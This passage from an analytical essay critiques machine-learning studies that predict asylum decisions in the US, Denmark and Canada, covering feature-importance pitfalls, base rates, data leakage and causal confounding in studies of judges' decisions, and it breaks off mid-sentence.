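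Who heard the case may have mattered a good deal, even though the judge's ID had an importance of only 0.7%. The judge's average grant rate is calculated from the decisions filed under that ID, so the two columns overlap heavily. A tree can also separate strict from lenient judges with one split on the average, but would need many splits on ID numbers in arbitrary order. Any influence the judge had is spread over the ID, the average, the last five decisions, the gender, the law school and other columns. The judge's gender had an importance of only 0.4%, although female judges granted 45% of claims and male judges 30%.

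Chen and Eagel also published the counts behind their accuracy. The forest correctly predicted 94,465 grants and 290,362 denials. It missed 30,009 grants and wrongly predicted a grant in 78,067 cases. The share it got right over the whole period is therefore

(94,465 + 290,362) ÷ 492,903 = 78.1%

Judges denied 74.7% of the claims, so the forest was 3.3 percentage points more accurate than a rule that always predicts denial. The 82% accuracy for 2013 would need to be compared with that year's denial rate, which the paper does not report. Accuracy understates the forest's advantage over that rule, because the forest correctly identified 76% of the grants and the rule would miss them all. However, 45% of the grants the forest predicted were denials.

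The second forest, which did not use the future information, had an average accuracy of 79% over the years. This average may weight the years differently from the 78.1% figure, so the two are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign of a large loss in accuracy. The two forests were roughly equally accurate, but their scores for nationality differed by a factor of four.

In simple charts, grant rates seemed to vary with the temperature on the day of the hearing, but all the weather features together had an importance of only 2%. Chen and Eagel suspect that raw temperature mostly duplicates information already in the hearing location, and that deviations from the local average might have predicted decisions better. They still say in their abstract that the weather may affect a claimant's fate, but neither a 2% importance nor a raw correlation is enough to support that claim.

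Their error analysis is more informative about the law. They trace about 40% of the errors in the early 2000s to one nationality in one court, apparently Congolese claimants in New York, and link these errors to the Second Congo War. If they are right, many of the errors came from a change in the danger that claimants faced at home. That danger is close to the centre of the legal test, and the forest had no feature that measured it well.

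### Thirteen features and six methods in Denmark

Katsikouli, Byrne and colleagues (*Machine Learning and Asylum Adjudications*, 2022) downloaded about 8,000 case summaries that the Danish Refugee Appeals Board had published for 2003 to 2020. They had no data on judges. The Danish Immigration Service had already refused all these claimants, so a grant in this dataset means the Board overturned a refusal.

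The team wrote text-matching rules to extract 13 features. Six can take many values: nationality, religion, ethnicity, type of claim, year of entry into Denmark and date of the decision. The other seven are gender, marital status, political involvement, military involvement, an earlier asylum application elsewhere, discrepancies in the case, and whether a medical examination supported a claim of torture. Two Danish-speaking team members checked 50 cases by hand. The rules were 100% accurate for nationality, years and type of claim, 96% accurate for gender, and at least 83% accurate for the rest.

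A random forest ranked religion, type of claim and entry date highest, followed by ethnicity, nationality and decision date. These are the only six features with many values. Katsikouli and colleagues do not name their importance measure, but the software they used computes impurity importance for forests by default, and that measure is biased towards features with many values. This bias alone could have put the six on top, so the ranking cannot confirm that nationality and religion deserve a high place. They may well deserve one, since both bear on the risk of persecution.

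A feature that matters to decisions can also rank low because it is rare or poorly measured. The Board granted asylum about twice as often when an examination supported a claim of torture as when it did not, but few of the summaries mention torture, so the feature cannot improve many predictions. Discrepancies made almost no difference to the grant rate, which is surprising because they are so closely tied to credibility. However, the feature recorded only whether a summary mentioned any discrepancies, which could include ones that were dismissed.

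Katsikouli and colleagues then trained models on each of the roughly 8,000 combinations of the 13 features, with each of six learning methods. Besides trees, forests and neural networks, they used naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent; logistic regression, which adds up weighted features; and support vector machines, which fit a boundary between the two outcomes. They trained the models once on all cases and once on a balanced sample, in which half the cases were grants.

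| Method | Accuracy, balanced sample | Accuracy, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 44–62% | about 78% |
| Logistic regression | similar to naive Bayes | similar to naive Bayes |
| Support vector machine | 42–61% | 22–78% |
| Neural network | up to 69% | up to 77% |
| Random forest | up to 82% | up to 85% |
| Decision tree | 44–78% | 83–92% |

The base rate explains much of the right-hand column. The lowest and highest figures for support vector machines, 22% and 78%, add up to 100%, as they would if one model predicted a grant for everyone and another a refusal for everyone. That puts the share of refusals at about 78%, compared with 83% in the fuller Danish files used for *SIDU-TXT*. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the neural network were therefore no better on the full data than always predicting refusal. Katsikouli and colleagues conclude that the naive Bayes models' predictions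 were mostly guesses.

The balanced sample is more revealing, because guessing is only 50% accurate. The best forest reached 82%. Choosing the best of 8,000 models always inflates the result somewhat through luck, but a gain of 32 points is far too large for luck alone, so some combinations of features clearly do help to predict the Board's decisions. On the full data, a model that predicts the most common outcome in every case is more than 70% accurate. Katsikouli and colleagues call it worrisome that an overwhelming number of models were at least 70% accurate, but that finding does not show that the features help to predict decisions.

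The figures for single decision trees are hard to reconcile with the other results. The Board refused most men and most women, so a tree given only the claimant's gender must predict refusal for everyone, and its accuracy must equal the base rate of about 78%. The reported minimum is 83%, so the range probably leaves out the weakest combinations. The best tree was also seven points more accurate than the best forest, although forests usually outperform single trees.

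Katsikouli and colleagues declined to infer bias from these results. The data exclude everyone who got asylum at first instance, and the Board's criteria for choosing which decisions to publish are unknown. Features such as religion, gender and nationality can also be legally relevant, and they contrast these with factors studied elsewhere that should not be, such as the judge's identity. They also object that many studies report the best result from a single method, when another method could have led to a different conclusion from the same data. They think a finding of bias would need a close reading of the cases or comparable data from other countries.

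Later Danish research has moved from extracted features to the text of the decisions. In *Danish Asylum Adjudication using Deep Neural Networks and Natural Language Processing*, Muddamsetty, Jahromi and colleagues set out to predict outcomes from more than 15,515 decisions by the Board. In *LLMs as annotators of credibility assessment in Danish asylum decisions*, Humblot-Renaux, Jahromi and colleagues (2026) test whether language models can label how a decision deals with credibility. Reliable labels would give a random forest the kind of legal feature that the 2022 study lacked.

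### The hearing date in Canada

Barale and colleagues had both procedural and legal features. In their 2025 study, they asked whether standard statistical methods can assess the fairness of asylum decisions, and applied three of them to AsyLex. The first compares grant rates between groups of cases. The second converts the text of each decision into a list of numbers, so that similarly worded decisions get similar numbers, and sorts the decisions into two clusters. The third trains two decision models, a random forest on the extracted features and a small neural network on the full text. The team repeated the analysis on 592 decisions by six judges, three who had refused every claim and three with above-average grant rates.

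The hearing date came first in the forest's ranking in both datasets. Barale and colleagues also added up the impurity importance within four groups of features. On the full data, the contextual group (judge, dates, tribunal, city and similar details) totalled 0.37, and references and procedure totalled 0.31. Demographic features and the group they call legally salient (credibility, legal ground and written explanations) each totalled 0.15. The totals for the six judges were almost the same, at 0.36, 0.28, 0.15 and 0.15.

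Barale and colleagues do not conclude that the tribunal is unfair. They write that a model can be accurate and rely on legally irrelevant features without the decisions being unfair, and that none of their three methods can tell bias from lawful discretion. This conclusion does not depend on the ranking, but the ranking is easy to quote without the conclusion, and several of the accompanying numbers need correcting or qualifying.

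### How well the Canadian models predicted

The forest with all features was 79.1% accurate on test cases. Judges refused 72.9% of the claims, so this is 6.2 points better than always predicting refusal. The team also trained forests on parts of the data:

| Features used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claimant information | 73.0% |
| Judge only | 73.2% |
| External features (dates, city, tribunal, judge, type of hearing) | 73.4% |
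| Locations | 73.5% |
| Claimant attributes, locations and documentary evidence | 73.9% |
| Legal grounds, credibility and explanations | 74.1% |
| All features | 79.1% |

No part on its own was more than 1.2 points above the base rate. With a test set of about 5,000 cases, roughly a fifth of those with a known outcome, each figure would have a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the parts is fairly uncertain. The legal features ranked first on this measure but joint last by impurity importance. A caption in the paper describes the models with procedural features as better than those with legal ones, but for accuracy this is true only in the small dataset of six judges.

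The paper's headline figure is an accuracy of up to 93.8%, but its results table lists 93.8 as the macro F1 score for the 592 decisions by the six judges. Test accuracy for those decisions was 77.0%, compared with 72.1% for always predicting refusal. Using only the external features, without the legal and demographic ones, gave 79.0%, but with so few cases a difference of two points means little.

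The F1 scores themselves cannot come from the same predictions as the accuracies. The F1 score for grants combines the share of predicted grants that were right with the share of real grants that the model found. Macro F1 is the average of this score and the corresponding one for refusals. Let a be the share of all cases that are correctly predicted grants, b the share that are correctly predicted refusals, and e the share of errors. Then

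macro F1 = ½ × [2a ÷ (2a + e) + 2b ÷ (2b + e)]

With two outcomes and a given error rate, macro F1 is largest when a and b are equal, and it then equals the accuracy, a + b. Macro F1 can therefore never exceed accuracy. Yet Barale and colleagues report a macro F1 of 89.8 and an accuracy of 79.1% for the full model, and macro F1 also exceeds accuracy in almost every other row of the table.

A likely explanation is that only the accuracy comes from the test set, since it is the only column with that label. The team also copied cases of one outcome to make the training data more balanced. If they did this before splitting the data for cross-validation, copies of the same case ended up in both the training and validation data, which would make the cross-validation scores far too high.

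The neural network was 94.9% accurate, nearly 16 points better than the forest, but its input was the full text of the decision, which normally includes the result. Barale and colleagues describe the difference as a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. In their 2023 paper on the dataset, they trained language models only on short extracts, about five words long on average, that the *Dataset Card for AsyLex* describes as directly stating the outcome. These models reached 99.34%. A classifier had also produced most of the outcome labels from the same extracts. The 2025 paper does not mention removing them before training the network. Unless the team did so, the 94.9% does not show how predictable a case was before the judge decided it.

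A milder form of this problem affects the random forest. Its features come from reasons that the judge wrote after deciding the case. Even the part of the data meant to represent a new case before the hearing contains only the evidence that the judge chose to mention.

### Where the three Canadian methods disagree

Barale and colleagues summarise which differences each method detected:

| Difference by | Grant rates | Text clusters | Decision models |
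|---|---|---|---|
| Year | yes | no | yes |
| City | yes | no | no |
| Claimant group | yes | country only | no |
| Judge | yes | yes | no |
| Legal ground | yes | yes | yes |

They take the disagreements as a sign that the methods are unreliable, but most of the conflicts between the first and third columns disappear once one considers what the numbers measure.

Judges' grant rates ranged from 0% to 100%, yet a forest with only the judge's ID was barely more accurate than the base rate. This is possible because knowing the judge changes a yes-or-no prediction only for judges who grant more than half of their claims. If one judge grants 5% and another 45%, refusal is the best prediction for both, so the judge's identity adds no accuracy despite the 40-point gap. The paper uses two different measures when it discusses the judge. Its statement that judge identity does not strongly predict outcomes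 refers to accuracy, while its statement that legal explanations fall short of signals such as the hearing date and the judge refers to impurity importance.

The largest difference between cities was 28.4 points, for Ottawa and Winnipeg. According to the 2023 paper, Winnipeg accounts for 0.48% of the 28,127 documents with a known hearing location, or about 135 documents, while Toronto and Montreal together account for 77%. Winnipeg's grant rate can affect very few of the forest's predictions, so a low score for the city is no evidence that decisions are alike across cities. The gap itself is also uncertain with so few cases.

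Women succeeded in 20% of cases, minors in 16.4% and LGBTQIA+ claimants in 12.2%, compared with an average of 26.3%. Gender, age and LGBTQIA+ status together accounted for only 5.6% of the total importance in the forest. A feature can have a tiny importance score even if it identifies a group with a large disadvantage, because the group may be small. Suppose 5% of claimants are LGBTQIA+. Their grant rate would then be about 15 points below everyone else's, but knowing who belongs to the group would reduce the squared error of the predictions by only half a percent.

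The six-judge dataset adds less than it seems to, because the team chose the judges for their extreme grant rates. A significance test was therefore bound to find a difference between the two sets of judges. LGBTQIA+ claimants did 54 points better before the three lenient judges than before the three strict ones, and minors did 20 points better. But the strict judges refused everyone, so no group could have done worse before the lenient judges. The strict judges granted 0% of claims when they cited nationality, but they also granted 0% on every other ground, so this result is not evidence about nationality as a legal ground.

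Accuracy for each group of claimants also needs to be compared with that group's own base rate. The forest was most accurate for LGBTQIA+ claimants, at 88.6%, and least accurate for women, at 75.5%. Judging by the grant rates above, always predicting refusal would be right for about 88% of LGBTQIA+ claimants and 80% of women. The forest was therefore barely more accurate than this simple rule for LGBTQIA+ claimants, and less accurate for women.

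### Groups of unequal size and a crowded date column

The comparison of 0.37 for the contextual group with 0.15 for the legally salient group depends on how the features are grouped. The contextual group contains eight kinds of feature and the legally salient group three, so the average per kind is about 0.05 in both. This average is not the right measure of a group either, because features overlap, but it shows that much of the contextual group's lead comes from having more kinds of feature.

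The middle group matters even more because it mixes legal citations and supporting evidence with procedural steps. If all of it counted as law, the total for law would be 0.46, compared with 0.37 for context. The published totals are consistent with any figure for law between 0.15 and 0.46.

The demographic group is similarly mixed. Gender, age and LGBTQIA+ status account for 5.6 of its 15 points, so most of the rest presumably comes from country of origin, which is often central to the legal question.

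Impurity importance is biased towards features with many possible values, so it favours dates and judge IDs, which have hundreds or more, over features with few, such as gender or the five Convention grounds. Dates also have an advantage because Barale and colleagues' program extracted them far more accurately than legal grounds. The judge's name was harder to find, and AsyLex includes it for only 18,691 of the 59,112 documents.

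The date feature may include dates other than hearing dates. One sample record in the 2023 paper lists four extracted dates. Two are the hearing and decision dates, both in December 2020, and a third is just the year 2020. The fourth, 4 April 2019, appears next to the form number on the cover page and seems to be the date of that version of the form. If the forest used this column unchanged, the "hearing date" also carries information about which form the tribunal used, and therefore about which tribunal it was.

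### What the Canadian documents are

Only 26,655 documents in AsyLex are labelled as a grant or refusal, and 7,020 of these (26.3%) are grants. Barale and colleagues use the same percentage as the average grant rate in their group comparisons, so those comparisons probably use less than half of the collection. Some of the yearly rates are based on very few documents. Grant rates range from 2.5% in 2000 to 40.1% in 2012, but AsyLex has only 183 documents from 2000, so the lower rate represents fewer than five grants.

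A more serious doubt is whether all of the documents in AsyLex concern refugees. The yearly counts for 2006 to 2012 add up to about 23,900. The appeal tribunal for refugees opened only at the end of that period, so nearly all of the Board's refugee decisions in those years came from the first-instance tribunal. *RPD Bulk Decisions Dataset* (Rehaag 2023) contains about 12,500 published decisions from that tribunal, in English and French, for 2002 to 2020. Even if all of them fell between 2006 and 2012, more than 11,000 documents in AsyLex would remain unexplained.

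The most likely source is the Immigration Appeal Division, which hears family sponsorship disputes. Among the phrases that the extraction program tagged as information about the claimant, "canadian citizen" was the second most common, with 4,508 occurrences. That phrase would be strange for a refugee claimant but natural for someone sponsoring a spouse. This is an inference from totals and phrases, and confirming it would require counting the documents by tribunal.

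If it is correct, the earlier documents are largely immigration appeals and the later ones largely refugee appeals, so the hearing date partly separates the two kinds of proceeding. The forest had a separate feature for the tribunal, but most documents have no entry for it, so the date could still act as a proxy for the tribunal.

Rehaag, whose 2026 study also relies on published Canadian decisions, warns that overall rates in such collections reveal little about the refugee system, and compares groups only within one source and level of that system. A similar check here would be to train a forest only on Rehaag's *RAD Bulk Decisions Dataset*, which contains about 27,000 decisions from the refugee appeal tribunal alone, from 2013 onwards. This would show how much of the hearing date's importance remains when all the cases come from one tribunal.

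### What the three rankings share

Features connected with time rank high in all three studies. In the United States these are summaries of a judge's or court's other decisions, in Denmark the dates of entry and decision, and in Canada the hearing date. Grant rates also changed over the years in all three datasets, so the link between time and outcomes is visible without impurity importance. But impurity importance favors features with many distinct values, such as dates, which probably explains part of the ranking in the Danish and Canadian studies.

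The forests had similar success, beating a rule that always predicts refusal by about 3 percentage points in the United States, about 6 in Canada and at most about 7 for the best Danish forest. Each ranking therefore describes a model that leaves most of the difference between granted and refused claims unexplained. All three studies also gave their forests some information from after the decision, whether a judge's later cases, a published summary or the written reasons.

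The rankings disagree most about factors that not every team could measure. The Danish ranking could not include the judge's identity, because the summaries do not name the judges. The American ranking could not include Convention grounds or credibility findings. Only Barale and colleagues had both kinds of information, so the claim that procedural factors rank above legal ones is based only on the Canadian data.

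Chen and Eagel classified the hearing date as case information, while Barale and colleagues classified it as context. In the first study, a high score for the date would therefore have supported the view that decisions depend on the individual claim, while in the second it would have weakened that view.

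## When a cue influences a decision and when it only accompanies the cause

A cue influences a decision if changing only the cue would change the decision. Suppose a clerk moves a hearing from March to September, while the claimant, the evidence and the danger in the home country stay the same. If the judge would have granted asylum in March but refuses it in September, the hearing date influenced the decision. Nobody can observe both outcomes for one claimant, so researchers must compare different claimants, and the comparison is valid only if the groups would have had equal chances of asylum had the cue been the same.

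Auditors also have to decide what may change along with the cue. If the cue is the hearing date, a later hearing may fall under a new statute or come before a judge who has since joined the tribunal. Auditors will want to count these changes as part of the date's influence if they are asking whether delay harms claimants, but hold them fixed if they are asking whether the season affects judges' moods.

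### Confounders, mediators and selection

A confounder is a common cause of the cue and the outcome. For example, a civil war can send many people abroad in the same year and give them strong asylum claims. That year is then associated with a high grant rate, although these people would have succeeded in any year if they had faced the same danger. Comparing cases that are alike on the confounder removes the problem, but only if the record contains the confounder.

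A mediator is a step through which the cue affects the decision. Detention makes it harder to find a lawyer, and claimants without a lawyer lose more often. If an analyst compares only claimants who have lawyers, the comparison leaves out this part of detention's effect. To measure the whole effect of a cue, the analyst should therefore adjust for confounders but not for mediators. An analyst can rarely tell the two apart from the dataset alone, because both are associated with the cue and the outcome, and the cue loses importance once the model includes either one. Distinguishing them requires knowledge of how the tribunal works.

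Selection means that a case's chance of entering the data depends on things that also matter to the outcome. In an invented example, 400 claims are split evenly among those with supporting documents, credible testimony, both, or neither. At first instance, officers grant the 100 claims that have both, and the other 300 claimants appeal. The appeal board considers only testimony. The 100 appellants with documents all lose, because officers already granted the documented claims that had credible testimony. Of the 200 appellants without documents, the 100 with credible testimony win. A random forest trained on the appeals would use the presence of documents to predict refusal, although documents helped at first instance and the board ignored them.

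### A falling grant rate without a change in the decisions

Suppose a tribunal decides 1,000 claims from two countries in each of two years. In both years, judges grant 60% of claims from country A and 10% of claims from country B. Only the share of claims from each country changes, because people flee the two countries at different times.

| | Claims from A | Granted | Claims from B | Granted | Overall grant rate |
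|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 800 | 480 | 200 | 20 | 50% |
| Year 2 | 200 | 120 | 800 | 80 | 20% |

The overall rate falls by 30 points, yet a claimant from either country has the same chance in both years. A model given only the year reduces the squared error from 0.2275 to 0.205. A model given only nationality reduces it to 0.165, and adding the year doesn't reduce it further. Leave-one-out importance for the year is therefore zero if the data include nationality and 0.0225 if they don't. The year's Shapley importance is 0.011 even when nationality is in the data, because Shapley importance also counts the case where the year is added first.

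An analyst can separate changes in the mix of claimants from changes in the decisions by applying the second year's grant rates to the first year's claimants. Here the result is 50% again, so the decisions did not change. If judges in year 2 had instead granted only 40% of claims from country A, the overall rate would have dropped to 16%. The new rates would give 34% for the first year's claimants, a loss of 16 points. The same change lowers the rate for the second year's claimants by only 4 points, because few of them come from country A. Both figures are correct for the group they describe.

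Even the drop from 60% to 40% within country A would not prove that judges had become stricter. Nationality is only a rough proxy for the danger a claimant faces, and the war in country A might have ended, leaving later claimants with weaker cases.

### What a date can stand for

The date of a real case accompanies many possible causes. Some are legal or political, such as a new statute, a court ruling or a change of government. Others are events in the countries people flee, such as the Second Congo War, which apparently caused many of the errors in Chen and Eagel's forest. Tribunals also hire and lose judges, and a growing caseload can leave less time for each claim. The date can also reflect which documents an archive holds, as it probably does in AsyLex, where the older documents seem to come largely from another kind of proceeding. Similarly, Canada's law of March 2026 diverts many late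 claimants to immigration officers, so the tribunal's data will contain different people from then on, even if its judges decide as before.

The Danish data show how hard it can be to choose among such explanations. The Refugee Appeals Board overturned unusually many refusals in 2013. Katsikouli and colleagues first considered whether this was because the Board gained members with different professional backgrounds that year. But the rate fell again in 2014, and another change in membership in 2016 made no significant difference. They think it more likely that the Board changed its legal interpretation for certain kinds of claim. It would then have overturned many refusals based on the old interpretation until the Danish Immigration Service, which makes the initial decisions, adopted the new one.

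If that is right, the Board's grant rate fell after the peak because of selection. Once the Immigration Service began to grant such claims itself, they no longer reached the Board, so the Board's grant rate dropped although the law had become more generous. Katsikouli and colleagues did not test this. One could test it by checking whether the extra grants of 2013 were concentrated in a few kinds of claim, and whether first-instance grants for the same kinds rose soon afterwards.

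### US grant rates in 2025 and 2026

In US immigration courts, the date has recently become a very strong cue to asylum decisions. TRAC's *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025) reports that judges granted 38.2% of asylum claims in August 2024 and 19.2% in August 2025. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that the grant rate in June 2026 was 5.5%, or 771 people. The decline began under President Biden, with the rate falling from above 50% earlier in his term to 32% at its end.

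The grant rate depends on which cases one counts. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram reports 497 grants out of 18,913 applications (2.6%) for February 2026, apparently including abandoned claims in the total. Nehamas, McCann and colleagues (2026) analysed court records for The New York Times and put the average rate over three months at 7%.

Staffing accounts for part of the fall in grant rates. TRAC counts 279 judges who were fired or resigned in fiscal years 2025 and 2026, equal to about 38% of those employed at the end of fiscal 2024. Nehamas and colleagues found that, under the second Trump administration, judges it later fired had granted 46% of claims, those who kept their jobs granted 15%, and new appointees granted about 6%. In *Era of Amnesty Is Over* (2026), the White House itself credits the president with replacing "activist judges" and presents the collapse in grant rates as a result.

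But replacing judges cannot explain the whole drop in the grant rate. The Times found that the administration had dismissed more than 100 of about 750 judges. Suppose 100 of the dismissed judges had stayed, with average caseloads and a grant rate of 46%, while the other 650 judges granted 15% of claims. The overall rate would have been about 19%, still far below the 32% at the end of Biden's term. This estimate is rough, partly because the dismissed judges decided their cases earlier in the period, when grant rates were generally higher. TRAC's data on individual judges support the same conclusion. Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout fiscal years 2021 to 2026, three quarters denied a larger share of claims in 2026 than in 2021, with an average increase of 33 percentage points.

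Pressure on the remaining judges is a plausible reason. More than two dozen judges told the Times they felt they had to order more deportations or risk losing their jobs. In a June 2025 memo, the acting head of the immigration courts threatened to discipline judges biased against the government's side. A Justice Department spokesman replied that the memo does not tell judges to rule for either party. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ pushes immigration judges to deny asylum in new training* (2026) relays a Bloomberg Law report that officials told newly hired judges to grant asylum only in rare circumstances. Since September 2025, judges have also had to hear four to six cases a day, up from about three under Biden.

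The mix of claimants also changed. The Asylumist's *Rumors of Asylum's Death Have Been Greatly Somewhat Slightly Exaggerated* (2026), a post on an immigration lawyer's blog, attributes part of the high denial rate to which applicants are now having their hearings. The Justice Department spokesman similarly argued that many people who entered under Biden had no legitimate claim. However, the Times found that grant rates also fell for people who arrived before Biden's presidency, and that the broad decline remained after adjusting for nationality, date of entry and detention.

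There is good evidence that similar claims are now much less likely to succeed than a few years ago, though no adjustment could account for the strength of each claimant's evidence. The evidence for this decline comes from following the same judges over time, comparing claimants of the same nationality and period of arrival, and knowing what the government did. A random forest would give the date high importance in these records, but that alone would not be enough to support the conclusion.

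### Lawyers, detention and decisions on paper

In Philadelphia's immigration court, judges denied about 82% of asylum applicants without a lawyer and 57% of those with one, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). A lawyer can help by finding evidence and fitting the claim to the legal test. But lawyers can also turn down hopeless cases, and claimants who can pay for one may have better access to documents. The 25-point gap probably combines the lawyer's influence with the advantages of people who get a lawyer. To estimate the lawyer's influence separately, a free legal service with more eligible applicants than places could choose among them by lottery and compare the outcomes of those who got a place and those who didn't.

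The usual grant rate omits one effect of detention. The Times found a sharp rise in the number of detainees who abandon their cases. Counting only claims that a judge granted or denied leaves these people out, although detention may be why they lost their chance of asylum. If the analyst counts them as denials instead, the claimants' choice is attributed to judges. Recording grants, denials and abandoned cases as separate outcomes avoids both errors.

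The effect of detention can also be hard to separate from the effect of the judge. TRAC's *Judge Shuting Chen* (2026), one of its reports on individual judges, notes that judges with specialised dockets may hear different kinds of cases from their colleagues in the same court. A judge who hears only detained people's cases may have a low grant rate because of detention, the claims, the judge's own views or all three.

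Canada's Immigration and Refugee Board selects simple, promising claims for file review, in which it decides them on paper without a hearing. It cannot refuse a claim this way, so every claim decided on paper is accepted. In 2025, 15% of claims were accepted on paper and about 63% were accepted overall, so the acceptance rate for the remaining claims was about (63 − 15) ÷ 85 = 56%. Whether a claim had a hearing would therefore be a strong cue, since claims without one succeeded 100% of the time and the rest about 56%. But skipping the hearing would not help a claimant whose case still had the complications that made a hearing necessary.

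The same cue can predict the opposite outcome in another setting. According to the Bloomberg Law report, officials advised new US judges to deny asylum without holding hearings. In a dataset of those judges' decisions, the lack of a hearing could accompany refusal, and it might also cause some refusals, because the claimant never gets to testify.

### Nationality, religion and gender

Demographic cues often accompany the danger that the law requires judges to assess. In the Danish data, the Board overturned almost half of the refusals of Eritreans, but none of the refusals of Moroccans or Libyans. Katsikouli and colleagues suggest checking whether the generally lower risk for people from Morocco and Libya justifies those results. Women succeeded slightly more often than men, which could reflect the kinds of persecution that women face in some countries. The danger a person faces may also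 depend on the combination of religion and region, so comparing religions across all nationalities reveals little.

It is also hard to say what changing only a claimant's nationality would mean. If an Eritrean claimant had been Moroccan, most of the story, the documents and the danger would have been different too. Changing only the nationality written in the file would give the judge a file that no longer made sense. A more useful comparison is between people from different countries who face the same degree of danger and have equally good evidence. That requires an independent assessment of danger, which none of the three forests had. Without it, a high score for nationality could mean that judges follow the law closely, that they are prejudiced, or both.

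### The previous case

Researchers have also looked for cues that are legally irrelevant and unrelated to the strength of the claim. Chen describes these cues as exogenous to the case. If outcomes differ with such a cue, that is evidence that the cue influences decisions.

The outcome of a judge's previous case is one cue that may influence the next decision. *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) studied sequences of decisions by US asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires. The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a coin is due to land tails after several heads. A judge who thinks this way expects a weak claim after granting a few in a row, and may see the next one as weaker than it is. In the asylum data, judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse a claim if they had granted the previous one. The paper estimates that the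 order of cases alone changed about 2% of the asylum decisions.

The effect of one decision on the next has to be measured by comparing decisions made by the same judge. Lenient judges have usually granted the previous claim and will probably grant the next one, so a comparison across all judges would make one grant seem to encourage another. The trend features in Chen and Eagel's forest, such as the number of grants among a judge's last five decisions, combine this stable difference between judges with any effect of the sequence. Their importance scores have no sign, so they cannot show that the two work in opposite directions.

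Court scheduling probably doesn't explain the pattern. Courts are more likely to produce runs of similar cases, for instance by scheduling claimants from one country together, than to place weak claims after strong ones, and such runs would make neighbouring decisions more alike. Chen and colleagues found that the reversal was stronger after longer streaks, when cases were similar or close together in time, and among less experienced and more moderate judges. Quotas or a wish to treat everyone fairly fit the evidence less well. Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak just after a very strong one. That would change the psychological explanation, but the previous case would still have influenced the decision.

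An importance ranking would almost certainly miss this effect by placing the feature near the bottom, even though it changed the outcome for some claimants. If half of the previous claims were granted, a gap of 3.3 percentage points would lower the squared error by only 0.033² ÷ 4 ≈ 0.0003, from a starting point of up to 0.25.

### Meal breaks and the order of cases

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, reported a much larger effect. They studied 1,112 parole board rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on prisoners' requests for release. Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65%, fell almost to zero by the end of each session and returned to about 65% after a break. They suggested that repeated decisions tire judges, who then prefer to leave things as they are, and that a break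 restores them.

This reading requires that the order of cases had nothing to do with their merits. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011), in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions*, interviewed people involved in the process and learned that the order was not random. The boards tried to finish all cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Those prisoners succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with a lawyer. Legal representation therefore confounded the relationship between position and outcome. Danziger and colleagues replied that the pattern persisted when they controlled for representation.

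Glöckner (2016) also noted in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* that favourable rulings took longer, averaging about 7.4 minutes compared with 5.2 for unfavourable ones. A judge who wants to start lunch on time may avoid opening a case that looks long, so the last cases before a break will tend to be short, and short cases are more often refusals. Glöckner's simulations showed that this can produce a steep fall in favourable rulings within each session and a jump after the break, even if hunger and fatigue have no effect. Breaks may still affect rulings, but probably much less than the raw pattern suggests.

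A random forest trained on these records would rank a case's position in the session very highly, which is appropriate if the aim is to predict rulings. To find out whether the position itself influences rulings, the boards could randomize the order of the cases.

### Temperature on the day of the hearing

Weather seems a better candidate for a cue that influences decisions, because lawyers can't control it. In *Temperature and Decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) analysed about 207,000 US asylum cases from 2000 to 2004. They compared warmer and cooler days while adjusting for the judge, the claimant's nationality, the city and month, the year, the day of the week, air pollution and other weather. For every 10°F (5.6°C) increase in temperature, the grant rate was 1.075 percentage points lower, or 6.55% of the average rate. The effect nearly disappeared when they used the temperature from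 the day before or after, as expected if the warmth on the day itself was responsible.

The result still depended on errors in the data. Spamann (2022), in *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, found that the court in Arlington, Virginia, had been matched with weather from Arlington, Texas, and that the daily averages used Greenwich time rather than local time. In about 27% of the cases, the judge had made no decision because the claimant had withdrawn or abandoned the claim. After these and other corrections, the estimate shrank to a fall of 0.39 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 1.12 points to a rise of 0.34.

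The date column was also misleading because it recorded when the court completed the case, which in 40% of decided cases was after the last hearing. Courts set hearing dates long in advance, but a judge who writes the decision later can choose when to finish it. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, gives an example that Spamann suggested. Some judges may dislike refusing people to their faces, so they put off those decisions and write them on hot days, when they would rather stay indoors. Refusals would then cluster on hot days even though the heat affected only when judges wrote them.

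Spamann also extended the data to 1990–2019 and used hearing dates. Across 606,754 decisions, the grant rate was 0.30 percentage points higher for each additional 10°F, with an interval from almost zero to 0.82 in the most cautious version of the analysis. This interval rules out the original effect. Spamann did not conclude that warmth makes judges more generous, and also found no effect of temperature on sentencing by US federal judges.

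In *Correction to Temperature and Decisions* (2022), Heyes and Saberian accepted several corrections and acknowledged that the result does not extend to the longer period. But they found a fall of 0.974 points for 2000–2004 after excluding Chinese applicants, who made up about a quarter of the cases. They excluded them because many Chinese claims fell under a special provision on forced population control, with different criteria and clearer evidence. Roodman infers that judges were supposed to have less discretion in these cases, but finds no sign of this in the data. In one earlier study, one judge granted none of the Chinese claims and another granted 90%.

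Roodman also repeated Heyes and Saberian's second analysis, of parole hearings in California. For 2012–2015, their corrected estimate was a fall of 3.6 points per 10°F. For 2016–2019, the same method gave a fall of 0.4 points, which could easily be due to chance. Studies elsewhere found essentially no effect in Australian criminal cases but some harsher outcomes on hot days in Texas and India. Roodman concludes that the original asylum finding arose through selective reporting, for example because journals prefer striking results. The evidence supports that conclusion for US asylum decisions, and it makes Chen and Eagel's suggestion that the weather may affect the outcome of a claim even less convincing.

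### When an importance score measures an effect

Under certain conditions, an importance score does have a causal meaning. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, work with a version of permutation importance that uses the best possible prediction instead of a fitted model. Let X be the cue, pₓ the share of cases with value x, and Z all the other features. Yₓ is the outcome that a case would have had if its cue had been set to x. They prove that

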